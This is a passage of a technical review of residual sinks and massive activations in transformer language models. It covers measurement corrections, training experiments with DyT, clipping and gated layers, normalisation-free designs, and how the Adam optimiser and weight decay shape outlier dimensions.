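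Weak steering can have other causes too. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that in the six models with the clearest cancellation, the next layer cancelled roughly a quarter to two fifths of even a random added direction. Li and Subramani report that steering was less effective in layers where a few components hold most of the variance. They judged success with a probe on the edited activations, with no RMSNorm in between, so a larger denominator cannot explain their result.

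A steering vector can also change the sink itself. If the sink value is 2 higher on average in cheerful text, adding ten times the difference raises a sink of 100 to 120 and shrinks the other dimensions by about 15% after RMSNorm. Setting the vector's sink component to zero prevents this, and comparing results with and without that component would show how much it affects steering.

### Choosing a correction

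| Correction | What it does to a residual sink | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the first position | Nothing | Can miss massive activations elsewhere |
| Scaling each token to the same length | Leaves its share unchanged | Loses differences in length |
| Subtracting the mean | Removes the constant part | Leaves the variation |
| Removing top components | Removes it only if it varies a lot | Can remove content |
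| Standardising | Removes the constant part and reduces the variation to that of any other dimension | Enlarges dimensions that hardly vary |
| Deleting the dimension | Removes it completely | Loses any content it carries and its information about scale |
| Reading after RMSNorm with gains | Shrinks it as much as the gain does | Gives a different result for each layer |

Standardising each dimension is a good default for comparing tokens within one layer. The means and standard deviations should exclude the first position. For measuring what a particular layer receives, activations read after that layer's RMSNorm, with its gains applied, are more faithful because they include the sink at the same scale as the layer's actual input.

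To measure how strongly a layer's input points in some direction w, one can move the gains and the denominator onto the direction. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) uses this form, which in the notation of the earlier sections is

Σⱼ w(j) · y(j) = Σⱼ [g(j) · w(j) / RMS(h)] · h(j)

Fixing RMS(h) at its observed value splits the right-hand side exactly into one term per dimension, or one per earlier layer. The sink's own term is small if its gain is small, but the sink still shrinks every other term by increasing the denominator.

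Applying the gains doesn't always remove the distortion. With a gain of 0.69 on the sink and 1.25 elsewhere, as in the small model from *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, the cosine in the first example falls only from 0.91 to 0.75. If the layer's weights, rather than the gains, suppress the sink, one has to multiply the vectors by those weights too before comparing them.

Deleting the sink dimension is simple and often adequate for cosines, which ignore length. It is riskier for distances, dot products and probes. Two tokens with the same content but sinks of 80 and 120 become identical after deletion, although after RMSNorm the first token's content is about 1.5 times as large as the second's. Recording RMS(h) for each token before deletion preserves that difference. The deletion should apply only to the copy used for measurement, since putting the edited vector back into the model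 would zero-ablate the sink.

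## Testing the explanation by changing how models are trained

Ablating a residual sink shows whether a trained model depends on it, but not whether the model needed to form one. Testing that requires training new models in which sinks can't form, or can't rescale the other dimensions, and comparing their losses with that of an ordinary model. Qiu and colleagues did this for about twenty designs. Their results show a close link between outliers and normalisation, but are weak evidence that models need residual sinks in particular.

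If a sink is useful because it increases the denominator of a normalisation, a model trained without that normalisation should not produce the sink. Its loss should also be higher, because it has one less way to rescale its other values. Suppressing the sink while keeping the normalisation should raise the loss for the same reason.

### The experiments

Most of the models have about 2 billion parameters, with 28 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. The team trained them on 120 billion tokens, with a peak learning rate of 0.0043 unless training failed at that rate. When a change added parameters, the team adjusted the feed-forward layers to keep the total constant. They report the largest activation and the final loss for each model.

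| Model | Peak activation | Final loss | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,000 | 1.964 | |
| Linear attention | 510 | 1.933 | −0.031 |
| DyT | 73 | 2.216 | +0.252 |
| Clipped at 10 or at 100 | Diverged | | |
| Clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 | +0.006 |
| GLU | 1,300 | 1.975 | +0.011 |
| **Gated attention** | 2,800 | 1.957 | −0.007 |
| Gated attention, DyT | 32 | 2.041 | +0.084 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 | +0.001 |
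| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 | +0.003 |
| Gated attention, GLU | 800 | 1.955 | −0.002 |

The last four rows give the change from the gated-attention model, and the others give the change from the baseline. The gated-attention rows are more informative here because gating weakens attention sinks and massive activations, so the outliers that remain should mostly be residual sinks.

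### Removing normalisation

Dynamic Tanh (DyT) comes from Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*. It replaces a normalisation layer with

y(j) = g(j) · tanh(α · h(j)) + b(j)

Here g(j) and b(j) are a learned gain and bias for each dimension, and α is one learned number for the whole layer. The tanh function is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. In the earlier example of 999 dimensions of size 1 and a sink of 100, RMSNorm turns these values into 0.30 and 30.2, whereas DyT with α at 0.5 and no further scaling turns them into 0.46 and 1.00. DyT shrinks the sink but gives the other dimensions the same values they would have without the sink.

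When Qiu and colleagues replaced RMSNorm with DyT, the peak activation fell from 6,000 to 73, as the hypothesis predicts. Training diverged quickly at the baseline's learning rate, however. The team tried four rates between 0.0005 and 0.004, and only the lowest worked. The final loss of 2.216 corresponds to a perplexity 29% above the baseline's. (The paper prints the gap as 0.259, which is the distance from the gated-attention model. From the baseline that it names as the comparison, the gap is 0.252.)

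They conclude that outlier-driven rescaling is essential for both stability and performance. But the DyT model also trained at about a ninth of the baseline's learning rate, and they report no RMSNorm model trained at that rate. A low learning rate can raise the loss by itself. Sun and colleagues (2026) cut the learning rate of an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model from 0.0003 to 0.000075, and its perplexity rose from 10.1 to 11.8, an increase of 0.16 in loss. Some of the 0.252 could also come from the lower learning rate.

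DyT also needs its own tuning in language models. Zhu and colleagues found that the starting value of α matters a lot in language models but little in other models, and that wider language models need smaller values. For a width of 2,048, the best starting values were 1.0 in attention layers and 0.5 in the rest. They also added a learned multiplier after the token embeddings. Qiu and colleagues report only the search over learning rates, so it is unclear whether they made these adjustments.

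Replacing RMSNorm with DyT changes more than rescaling, even when DyT is well tuned. *SeeDNorm* (2025) shows that RMSNorm adjusts gradients to the length of its input during backpropagation and DyT does not. DyT's gradients also nearly vanish where tanh levels off. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes DyT as fragile in deep models and proposes keeping its inputs out of that flat range. Any of these effects could make training unstable even in a model that did not need residual sinks.

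The DyT model with gated attention trained stably even at the baseline's learning rate, did best at 0.002, and ended 0.084 above the ordinary gated-attention model. Gated attention does not let one dimension of the residual stream rescale another, so most of the plain DyT model's trouble probably came from attention. Adding a learned gate after each DyT layer narrowed the gap further, to 0.018.

When linear attention replaced softmax, the other normalisation, the model lost its massive activations, kept its residual sinks, and reached a lower loss than the baseline. The residual sinks would be expected to remain, since the model still used RMSNorm. The lower loss is harder to interpret because the type of linear attention that Qiu and colleagues cite has its own learned gates, which may do the rescaling that softmax did.

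### The precedent in image generation

The idea that outliers make use of normalisation predates this work on language models. Karras and colleagues proposed it for StyleGAN, the image generator described earlier, whose normalisation erased the relative strengths of the feature maps. They proposed that the spikes carried this information past the normalisation.

Simply removing the normalisation slightly improved image quality, but it would have meant giving up control over style at separate scales. They therefore replaced it with a step called demodulation, which rescales the weights instead of the activations:

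w″ = w′ / √(Σ w′² + ε)

The sum runs over the weights that feed one output map, and ε is a tiny constant. The division brings the output to the right size on average, using assumptions about the input instead of its actual values, so a spike in the image can't change the denominator. It also removed the droplet-shaped blobs that the spikes had caused. FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, went from 4.40 to 4.39 on faces and from 3.27 to 3.04 on cars.

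StyleGAN is good evidence that a network can learn to use outliers to control a normalisation. It also suggests that the outliers may only be a workaround for something the normalisation removed, in which case a different design can do without both the outliers and the normalisation. Qiu and colleagues cite StyleGAN as a precedent, but their DyT result would look much the same on either view, because removing normalisation also removes whatever else it does for training.

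### DyT in other studies

Studies differ widely on whether DyT worsens a model's performance. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared DyT with LayerNorm in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, after tuning the starting value of α. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) tested a 64-million-parameter model. The models used different data, so only the differences between DyT and normalization are comparable across rows.

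| Study | Model | Loss with normalisation | Loss with DyT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 70 billion parameters | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.00 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 7 billion | 1.59 | 1.60 | +0.01 |
| Sun and colleagues (2026) | 7 billion | 2.31 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Chen and colleagues | 124 million | 2.94 | 2.97 | +0.03 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 2 billion | 1.964 | 2.216 | +0.252 |
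| *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* | 64 million | 3.635 | 4.313 | +0.678 |

(The losses for Sun and colleagues are the logarithms of their perplexities.) Jiachen Zhu, the DyT paper's first author, also worked on the studies by Sun and by Chen, so the four best results are not fully independent. They may also reflect more experience in tuning DyT. Still, a 70-billion-parameter DyT model matched its RMSNorm counterpart after 200 billion training tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that transformers can't train well without outlier-driven rescaling in the residual stream.

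Replacing normalisation with DyT may itself still raise the loss slightly. Chen and colleagues compared DyT and normalised versions of ten trained models, and the DyT version had the higher training loss in all ten. They suggest that a fixed function fits less closely because it can't adapt to the statistics of its input. Fitting less closely helps when data is scarce. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, the 64-million-parameter model trained on 1 million tokens memorised the text with ordinary normalisation and reached a validation loss of 9.3, compared with 6.8 with DyT. Language models usually train on far more text than they can memorise, so for them a poorer fit is mostly a disadvantage. DyT lacks the ability to adapt its rescaling from token to token, which could explain a penalty of 0.01 to 0.03.

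Zhu and colleagues instead hypothesise that normalisation is important because it squashes extreme values. In trained vision and speech models, they plotted the inputs of LayerNorm against its outputs and found S-shaped curves, in which the most extreme values shrank the most. When they replaced the tanh in DyT with plain multiplication by α, training failed. For a residual sink, their explanation implies that normalisation is useful because it shrinks the sink itself, whereas Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that the sink causes normalisation to shrink all the other values. DyT squashes the sink without using it to rescale the other values, so its good results favour Zhu and colleagues' explanation.

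### Clipping the outliers

Clipping leaves RMSNorm in place and caps every value in the residual stream at a fixed limit. In the baseline, limits of 10 and 100 made training diverge early. A limit of 1,000 caused frequent jumps in the loss and raised the final loss by 0.006. These limits cut off both massive activations and residual sinks, so the damage can't be attributed to either one.

With gated attention, training converged even at a limit of 10, which is 1/280 of the model's usual peak, and the loss rose by only 0.003. At a limit of 1,000, the loss rose by 0.001. Qiu and colleagues infer that the instability comes mainly from disrupting attention, which fits these results well. They also infer that residual sinks "contribute meaningfully to performance". The evidence for this is a perplexity increase of about 0.3%.

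Transformers can train and form attention sinks without values above 100, despite the divergence at 100. The 2026 paper by Sun and colleagues includes a model that applies RMSNorm to each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, and normalises only the queries and keys on the input side. Its values peaked at 92 and its perplexity was 10.0, compared with 3,818 and 10.1 for the ordinary pre-norm model, and its attention sinks were nearly as strong. A model can evidently learn to work with small values if the architecture favours them from the start of training.

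Clipping may also leave residual sinks in place, because it limits their absolute size, while their effect under RMSNorm depends on their share of the vector's length. If the other 2,047 dimensions have size 0.1, a sink of 10 has a sink share of 0.91 and reduces their normalized values to 0.41 times what they would be without it. Several dimensions can also produce the effect of one larger sink, since sixteen of them at 10 add as much to the denominator as one at 40. The clipped model may therefore have kept its residual sinks and shrunk everything else, in which case the small drop in performance is little evidence of whether it needed them.

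An ordinary clipping function passes no gradient back through a value beyond its limit, so clipping could do some harm unrelated to rescaling. Reporting the sink share of the clipped models would help show whether the harm comes from lost rescaling or blocked gradients. A more direct experiment would limit each dimension's share of the RMSNorm denominator instead of its absolute size.

### Bounded feed-forward gates

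A gentler way to limit outliers is to change the feed-forward layers, where most of them originate. SwiGLU multiplies one projection of its input, u, by a gate computed from another, z:

SwiGLU: u · z · sigmoid(z)

GLU: u · sigmoid(z)

GLU's gate is a sigmoid, which lies between 0 and 1. When the gate's input z is large and positive, doubling the layer's input therefore only about doubles the GLU product, but it makes the SwiGLU product about four times as large. During training, the peak activation passed 40,000 with SwiGLU and reached about 10,000 with GLU. By the end, it was 6,000 with SwiGLU and 1,300 with GLU. The GLU model's final loss was 0.011 higher than the SwiGLU model's.

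Researchers already knew that GLU does slightly worse than SwiGLU. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because GLU produces outliers less easily. Their best evidence is that the disadvantage disappears with gated attention, where GLU was 0.002 ahead. If GLU were simply a weaker layer, it is not obvious why gating the attention output would help it catch up.

But this result also suggests that the outliers mattered in attention. In the gated-attention models, switching to GLU cut the peak from 2,800 to 800 without raising the loss. If those peaks belonged to residual sinks, the models did just as well with sinks less than a third as large.

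### Small differences from single runs

The peak activations may have come from massive activations rather than residual sinks. Peak activation is also a poor guide to how much a model relies on outliers. In the 2026 paper by Sun and colleagues, models with a perplexity of 10.1 had peaks ranging from 186, with gated attention, to 42,365, when the training loss left out the first 1,024 positions of each text.

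Several of the differences in loss are also very small, and Qiu and colleagues report no repeated runs. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) reports results for models trained six times each with different random seeds, and the standard deviation of the final loss was between 0.001 and 0.004. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large. Those models have at most 30 million parameters, and a model with 2 billion may vary less. Still, increases of 0.001 and 0.003 could easily be chance. The increase of 0.252 for DyT could not, but it has too many possible causes to be a clear test of the explanation.

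The full title of the paper by Qiu and colleagues calls outlier-driven rescaling "essential for transformer training". The runs that diverged give this claim some support for attention in an ordinary softmax model. But in the runs most relevant to residual sinks, suppressing the sinks raised the loss by a few thousandths. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not investigate why training should need rescaling.

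### Models without per-token normalisation

If a model trains well with no shared denominator acting on the residual stream, residual sinks can't be essential in general. Several designs come close to removing this denominator, but some keep a normalisation where a sink could still act.

| Design | Final normalisation | Other normalisation outside softmax | Largest language model trained from scratch | Result |
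|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaperNorm, inner layers only | Kept | Fades out during training | 30 million | Loss 0.7% higher |
| TaperNorm, all layers | Fades out during training | Fades out during training | 30 million | Loss 0.8% higher |
| Derf | Replaced | None | 124 million | Equal |
| DyT, by Zhu and colleagues | Replaced | None | 70 billion | Equal |
| Outlier Protected block | Removed | Queries and keys | 7 billion | Equal at 1.2 billion |

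TaperNorm is the method of Kanavalau and colleagues. It starts as RMSNorm and gradually becomes a fixed multiplication:

y(j) = q · g(j) · h(j) / RMS(h) + (1 − q) · k · g′(j) · h(j)

The factor q stays at 1 during learning-rate warmup, which takes the first 5% of training, and then falls smoothly to 0. The constant k makes the two halves match as closely as possible when q starts to fall. g′ is a second set of learned gains. Once q is 0, no dimension can affect another in that layer.

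In models with 1 to 30 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, removing all the inner normalisations this way raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%. The final normalisation was harder to remove because it stops the length of the last vector from affecting the prediction. Without it, a longer vector means larger logits, which reduce the loss whenever the right token already has the largest logit, so training keeps increasing the length. For instance, doubling logits of 4, 2 and 0 cuts the loss from 0.14 to 0.02 if the first token is correct.

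To stop this, Kanavalau and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

λ · (RMS(h) − s)²

Here s is the average size of the final vectors during warm-up, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, the final normalisation could be removed too, for a total degradation of 0.8% to 1.8%. The penalty applies only in training, and nothing in the finished model divides one dimension by the size of the others.

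TaperNorm provides only moderate evidence that models don't need residual sinks. Normalisation is fully active early in training and partly active for much of the rest, so a sink could help during that time. In the version that keeps the final normalisation, a sink could also set the model's confidence. Kanavalau and colleagues note that they did not test the large outliers seen in modern language models, and their small models may not have had strong residual sinks to begin with. They also used TaperNorm to remove LayerNorm from GPT-2 models by further training, as Baroni and colleagues had done, but those models were first trained with LayerNorm.

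Derf, from Chen and colleagues, is a cleaner case because it replaces every normalisation layer in GPT-2, including the final one. It resembles DyT but uses the error function, another S-shaped curve, with a learned shift. Chen and colleagues chose this function after comparing many candidates on image models. GPT-2 with Derf matches LayerNorm's validation loss of 2.94, but its training loss is slightly higher, at 2.970 against 2.948. This is their only test on ordinary text, and the model has 124 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the result holds at larger sizes.

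In 2024, He and colleagues introduced the Outlier Protected block, which removes the normalisation before each layer and the final normalisation. To compensate, it scales down what each layer adds to the residual stream and normalises the queries and keys. A model with 1.2 billion parameters using this block reached a perplexity of 13.9 after 4.2 billion tokens, the same as an ordinary model. They also tested the block at up to 7 billion parameters and report that it did not slow training. A sink could still influence the queries and keys through their normalisation, but not the values or the feed-forward layers.

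This is also the only study here whose outlier measure puts an upper limit on how large a residual sink could have been. In the model with 1.2 billion parameters, the kurtosis of the residual stream stayed at about 20 or below. The stream has 2,048 dimensions, so no single dimension held more than about a tenth of the average squared length. A dimension of that size would shrink the others by only 5% if an RMSNorm followed. An ordinary model's kurtosis was up to 10,000 times higher in some layers at some points in training.

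All these models keep softmax attention, so they can still rescale through attention sinks. Qiu and colleagues list their plain DyT model as having no rescaling in attention either. But the DyT model that Sun and colleagues trained in 2026 had a higher attention sink score than their ordinary model (61% against 46%). Its peak activation was only 153, so its attention sinks did not depend on very large values in the residual stream.

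## Why a few fixed dimensions grow large

Ordinary training produces residual sinks even though some models train well without them, so something in the usual setup must favour them. A full explanation has to cover why large values align with single dimensions, why they grow, and what determines which dimensions are affected. The optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, explains much of the alignment. The causes of growth are less clear because most of the evidence comes from massive activations at the first token.

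### Why large values line up with single dimensions

Rotating a transformer's residual stream need not change the model's predictions, so hardly anything in its arithmetic favours putting a large value in one dimension. If training produced a random rotation, a component of length 100 in a stream of 1,280 dimensions would add only about 2.8 to a typical dimension.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for what breaks this symmetry. Their model had 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 dimensions exceeded 6 somewhere in the test text. They also computed the kurtosis of each token's vector, which is about 3 when the vector points in a random direction. The average was far above 3, and randomly rotating the same vectors brought it down to almost exactly 3. Because the average covers many tokens,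 it mostly reflects ordinary ones, so the result is relevant to residual sinks and not just to massive activations.

The trainable gains probably don't cause the large dimensions, even though each gain scales a single dimension. Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that has one gain for the whole vector and therefore treats all directions alike. The loss stayed the same, and the outliers became, if anything, slightly more extreme. He and colleagues removed the trainable gains altogether. In their 130-million-parameter models, this version had the highest kurtosis of all the designs they compared. The tiny gains that Qiu and colleagues found on residual sinks are therefore probably a response to the sinks.

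Rounding error doesn't seem to explain why large values align with single dimensions. Low-precision numbers lose accuracy when a large value is added to a small one, so a model might benefit from keeping them in separate dimensions. But when Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated a finished model, its loss changed by much less than it varies between random seeds. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the stream. When all layers shared one rotation, the stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, but the outliers reappeared in the axes in which the layers computed. When every read and write had a different rotation, the outliers nearly disappeared there too. Both models reached about the same loss as the ordinary one, so the alignment seems to be a side effect that training doesn't need.

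That left the optimiser. Most language models train with Adam, which changes each weight w by

change in w = −η · m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of that weight's gradient, v is a running average of its square, η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny constant. Because Adam scales each weight separately, its steps depend on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, so it moves in the direction (1, 1). If we first rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam changes only the first weight, and rotating back gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Plain gradient descent moves in the direction (0.6, 0.8) with or without the rotation.

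*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measures this difference on a small matrix-fitting task. A general rotation changed the matrix that Adam learned by about a third of its size, but reordering the dimensions or flipping their signs changed nothing. None of these operations affected gradient descent beyond rounding error. So Adam favours the axes over other directions but treats all axes alike, which fits the finding that the index of an outlier dimension has no special meaning.

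Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the large dimensions to Adam after ruling out other causes. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. The SGD model needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is why this test is not usually repeated on large models.

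He and colleagues tried less drastic changes. Raising Adam's ε, which makes it adapt less to individual weights, reduced outliers, as did lowering the learning rate. They also tested SOAP, an optimiser that runs Adam in rotated axes that it learns during training. In a 125-million-parameter model, SOAP cut kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 on their scale, where 1 means all dimensions are equally large, and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. In a model with a form of gated attention, SOAP cut kurtosis only from 28.8 to 16.7. Gating mainly suppresses massive activations, so Adam may matter less for the outliers that remain, though the study did not separate the two kinds of outlier.

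### A model trained without outliers

The largest test comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, who trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens without the usual outliers. They made three changes:

- **Optimiser.** They replaced Adam with Muon for everything except the embeddings. Muon writes the averaged gradient of a weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ holds the sizes, and then uses UVᵀ as the update. Rotating the axes beforehand simply rotates the update.
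- **Gains.** They used a single gain for the whole vector.
- **Embeddings.** They kept Adam for the embeddings to save computation, and added a learned matrix after them to spread any outliers over many dimensions. A similar matrix sits before the output.

In shorter runs of 100 billion tokens, switching to Muon alone barely helped, and every partial version still had outliers. The table combines these runs with the earlier experiments.

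| Study | Optimiser | Gains | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Adam | One per dimension | Excess kurtosis 1,819 |
| Elhage and colleagues | Adam | One for the whole vector | As strong as before |
| He and colleagues | AdamW | None | Strong |
| Park and colleagues | Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | One per dimension | Excess kurtosis 1,575 |
| Park and colleagues | All three changes | One for the whole vector | Excess kurtosis 0.04 |
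| Caples and Neuhaus | SGD | Unchanged | Excess kurtosis about 0 |

(AdamW is Adam with a separate weight-decay step.) At 1.4 billion parameters, then, no single component is responsible for the outliers. They form with Adam even when the gains favour no dimension, and with Muon when the gains and embeddings still favour some. The model with all three changes averaged 41.4 across ten benchmarks, compared with 41.5 for the Adam model, and had slightly lower perplexity (11.2 against 11.4). It also kept its attention sinks.

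*S2D* (2026), which proposes a training method for low-precision models, concludes from several of these studies that extreme magnitudes are mostly artefacts of optimisation and not functionally necessary. There is good evidence that a model doesn't need large values in single dimensions, but much less evidence on whether it needs a large shared component in some direction.

Rotating a vector doesn't change RMSNorm's denominator, which depends only on the vector's length. If the sink in the earlier example (999 dimensions of size 1 and a sink of 100) pointed in a random direction instead, it would add about 3 to each dimension and produce almost no excess kurtosis, but RMSNorm would still scale everything orthogonal to it by about 0.30. A single gain couldn't mute this component, but the next layer's weights could.

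Park and colleagues' model could therefore contain a residual sink spread over all its dimensions. To check, one can average the residual-stream vectors over all tokens except the first, then measure how much of each token's squared length lies along that average. A small share would show that the model doesn't rely on a constant component to set scale, which kurtosis can't show.

### How a large vector damps gradients

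The main account of growth concerns massive activations. During training, gradients travel backwards through the model and show how each earlier value affects the loss. On the way into a layer's input they pass through RMSNorm, whose matrix of derivatives is

J = [1 / RMS(h)] · diag(g) · (I − h·hᵀ / ‖h‖²)

Here diag(g) multiplies each dimension by its gain. The last factor removes the part of a gradient that lies along h, because changing only the length of h doesn't change the output. It can't lengthen any vector, so J can multiply the size of a gradient by at most

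max |g(j)| / RMS(h)

In the example, adding the sink of 100 raises the RMS from 1.00 to 3.32, so this limit falls to 0.30 of its earlier value. The sink shrinks the other dimensions by the same factor, √(1 − r²), in the forward pass. It does not reduce gradients that bypass the layer along the residual stream.

Chen, Lin and Yao, in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, argue that massive activations exist because of this damping. A token's value vector receives a gradient from every later token that attends to it, in proportion to the attention weight:

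gradient at token s = Σₜ a(t, s) · G(t)

Here a(t, s) is the attention from token t to token s, and G(t) is the gradient at the attention output of token t. If 1,000 later tokens each give half of their attention to the first token, the first token's value vector receives half of each later token's gradient. The sum is about 500 times as large as one typical gradient if the gradients all point the same way, and about 16 times as large if their directions are unrelated.

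Researchers have used the term "gradient sink" for a token whose gradient is much larger than those of other tokens. In four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in smaller models they trained themselves, they compared the gradient at the first token with the average over the next 31. The median ratio across layers was typically between 10 and 100, and most of the excess came through the value vectors. The first token's vector was largest in the layers that amplified its gradient most, so RMSNorm damped the gradient most strongly there. As a result, the gradient in the residual stream changed little from layer to layer.

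If massive activations grow to damp these gradients, damping them in another way should make massive activations unnecessary. To test this, Chen, Lin and Yao introduced V-scale, which rescales each value vector v:

v̂ = v · ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

C is learned for each head. V-scale greatly reduces the gradient that reaches sink tokens, because they tend to have very small value vectors, and barely changes it for tokens with large value vectors. In a 0.3-billion-parameter model, the median gradient ratio fell from 40.3 to 5.6. The attention sinks remained strong, but the massive activations became much smaller. A 1-billion-parameter model behaved the same way.

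V-scale also shrinks small value vectors in the forward direction, which could have caused the change by itself. But massive activations were again much smaller in another 0.3-billion-parameter model, where V-scale altered only the gradients, not the forward calculations. This is strong evidence that gradients at the first token help produce massive activations, although only dense models similar to Llama were tested.

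### Whether damping can explain a residual sink

The same explanation works poorly for a dimension that is large on every token, because gradients can't build up unusually on all tokens at once. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so the average token receives a total of 1. If the first token receives half of all the attention, the others receive 0.5 on average, so they have no unusual build-up for a residual sink to damp.

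Residual sinks also occur in models without ordinary attention sinks, such as GPT-OSS, so attention sinks are unlikely to be their cause. The V-scale experiments don't resolve this question because they give the length of whole vectors, not the size of individual dimensions on ordinary tokens.

A residual sink still damps the gradients that return through RMSNorm on every token, which might stabilise training in some other way. But if it damps all of a weight's gradients by the same factor, the optimiser mostly cancels the effect, because Adam's m and √v shrink equally. To influence training much, the damping would have to differ between tokens or change the balance between gradients that pass through a layer and those that bypass it.

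He and colleagues offer a lead that fits residual sinks better. If all token vectors have the same length, their measure of kurtosis is tied to how similar the tokens are:

average squared cosine = Kurtosis / d + C

In this formula, C is never negative and measures how strongly different dimensions vary or stay large together. Suppose every token has the same vector, so all cosines are 1. If that vector is (√d, 0, …, 0), kurtosis is d and C is 0. If it is (1, 1, …, 1), kurtosis is 1 and C makes up almost the whole sum. Similar tokens must therefore share some component, but that component can be spread across many dimensions. He et al. found that the link between similarity and outliers depends on whether the optimiser scales each weight separately, as Adam does.

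In an early layer of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 at about the same point in training as the average similarity between tokens peaked above 0.8. Spikes at a few tokens could not make most pairs of tokens this similar, so the large dimensions were probably large on most tokens, as residual sinks are. Making each layer add less to the residual stream reduced both measures. But a sink itself makes tokens more similar, so the similarity may be a result of the sink rather than its cause.

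### What picks out the dimensions

The index of a large dimension is mostly a matter of chance. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon and colleagues compared versions of Pythia-410m that differ only in their random seed. The three largest dimensions at the sink token were:

| Seed | Largest dimensions |
|---|---|
| Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

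No dimension appears twice, but which dimensions grow largest is settled early in training. In the default run, the eventual top three held the first three places from about step 4,000 of 143,000 to the end. In a 51-million-parameter model, the top dimension changed from 221 to 308 to 207 before settling by about step 5,000.

These measurements concern massive activations, but persistently large dimensions seem to settle in a similar way. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* reports that outliers move between dimensions early in training, from roughly step 400 to step 5,400, and later stay in a small fixed set. This happened with both softmax and linear attention. The outliers were measured in the inputs to weight matrices rather than in the residual stream, so some may not be residual sinks.

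The LessWrong post *Finding the uncertainty vector in GPT2 scale transformers* traces how one dimension came to be large on nearly every token. The model has 768 dimensions, and the process starts with the word "the", which makes up 3.4% of the training text:

1. By chance, the starting vector for "the" had a value of −3.72 in dimension 275. This pulled the dimension's average over the text down to −0.22, one of the most extreme averages of any dimension.
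2. In the first training step, words that often follow "the" received lower output weights in dimension 275, and most other words received higher ones. The words with lower weights are also common in general.
3. In the second step, the feed-forward layers learned to push tokens towards the output weights of common words. They therefore pushed dimension 275 further down on 98% of tokens.
4. This made the dimension useful for predicting common words after almost any token, so the cycle continued.

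By step 600, a vector that was zero everywhere except dimension 275 predicted roughly how often each word occurs. The model's output layer has no bias, which would have been an easy place to store word frequencies. Dimension 275 carries content, like the outliers that favour frequent words in the study by Macocco and colleagues. It could also rescale the other dimensions at the final normalisation, but the post does not test that.

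The feedback loop alone doesn't explain why the large value ended up in one dimension. The starting vector for "the" points in a random direction, and plain gradient descent would strengthen that direction regardless of how it lines up with the individual dimensions. Something else must concentrate the growth in one dimension, most likely an optimiser that scales each weight separately. The post follows only one training run.

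Other studies trace massive activations through the weights of trained models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that they arise in a single layer and then persist. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that one input dimension of that layer's feed-forward part triggers them. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this is dimension 894. After normalisation, its value at the first token is about 8.8, while every other dimension is below 2.

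When Mao and colleagues fed the layer random numbers, it produced massive activations if they put the largest number in dimension 894, but not if they put it in dimension 0 or 1742. A large value in dimension 894 activates mainly one column of the layer's output matrix, and the largest entries in that column determine which dimensions grow. This explains why those particular dimensions grow in a trained model, but not how training produced those weights. It also can't directly explain a residual sink, because ordinary tokens don't have the large value that triggers this growth.

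### How weight decay limits their size

Weight decay shrinks every weight at each training step, in proportion to a coefficient λ. A dimension grows as long as the optimiser increases the weights that write to it faster than decay shrinks them. McClendon and colleagues varied λ from 0.05 to 0.4 in their 51-million-parameter model and found that the peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to λ to the power −1/2, so quadrupling λ about halved the peak. The peak also came earlier with more weight decay. With no weight decay, the activation did not peak during the run.

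A simple balance gives the same power. If the push on the weights falls in proportion to 1/M as the activation's size M grows, and the pull of decay grows in proportion to λM, then they are equal when

k / M = λM, so M = √(k / λ)

for some constant k. McClendon and colleagues chose the 1/M form to match their measurements, so the formula summarises the result and doesn't independently predict it.

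They also resumed training from a point near the peak, with and without weight decay. The median size of the dimensions at the sink token kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate declined as usual. The largest activation only levelled off at a constant learning rate.

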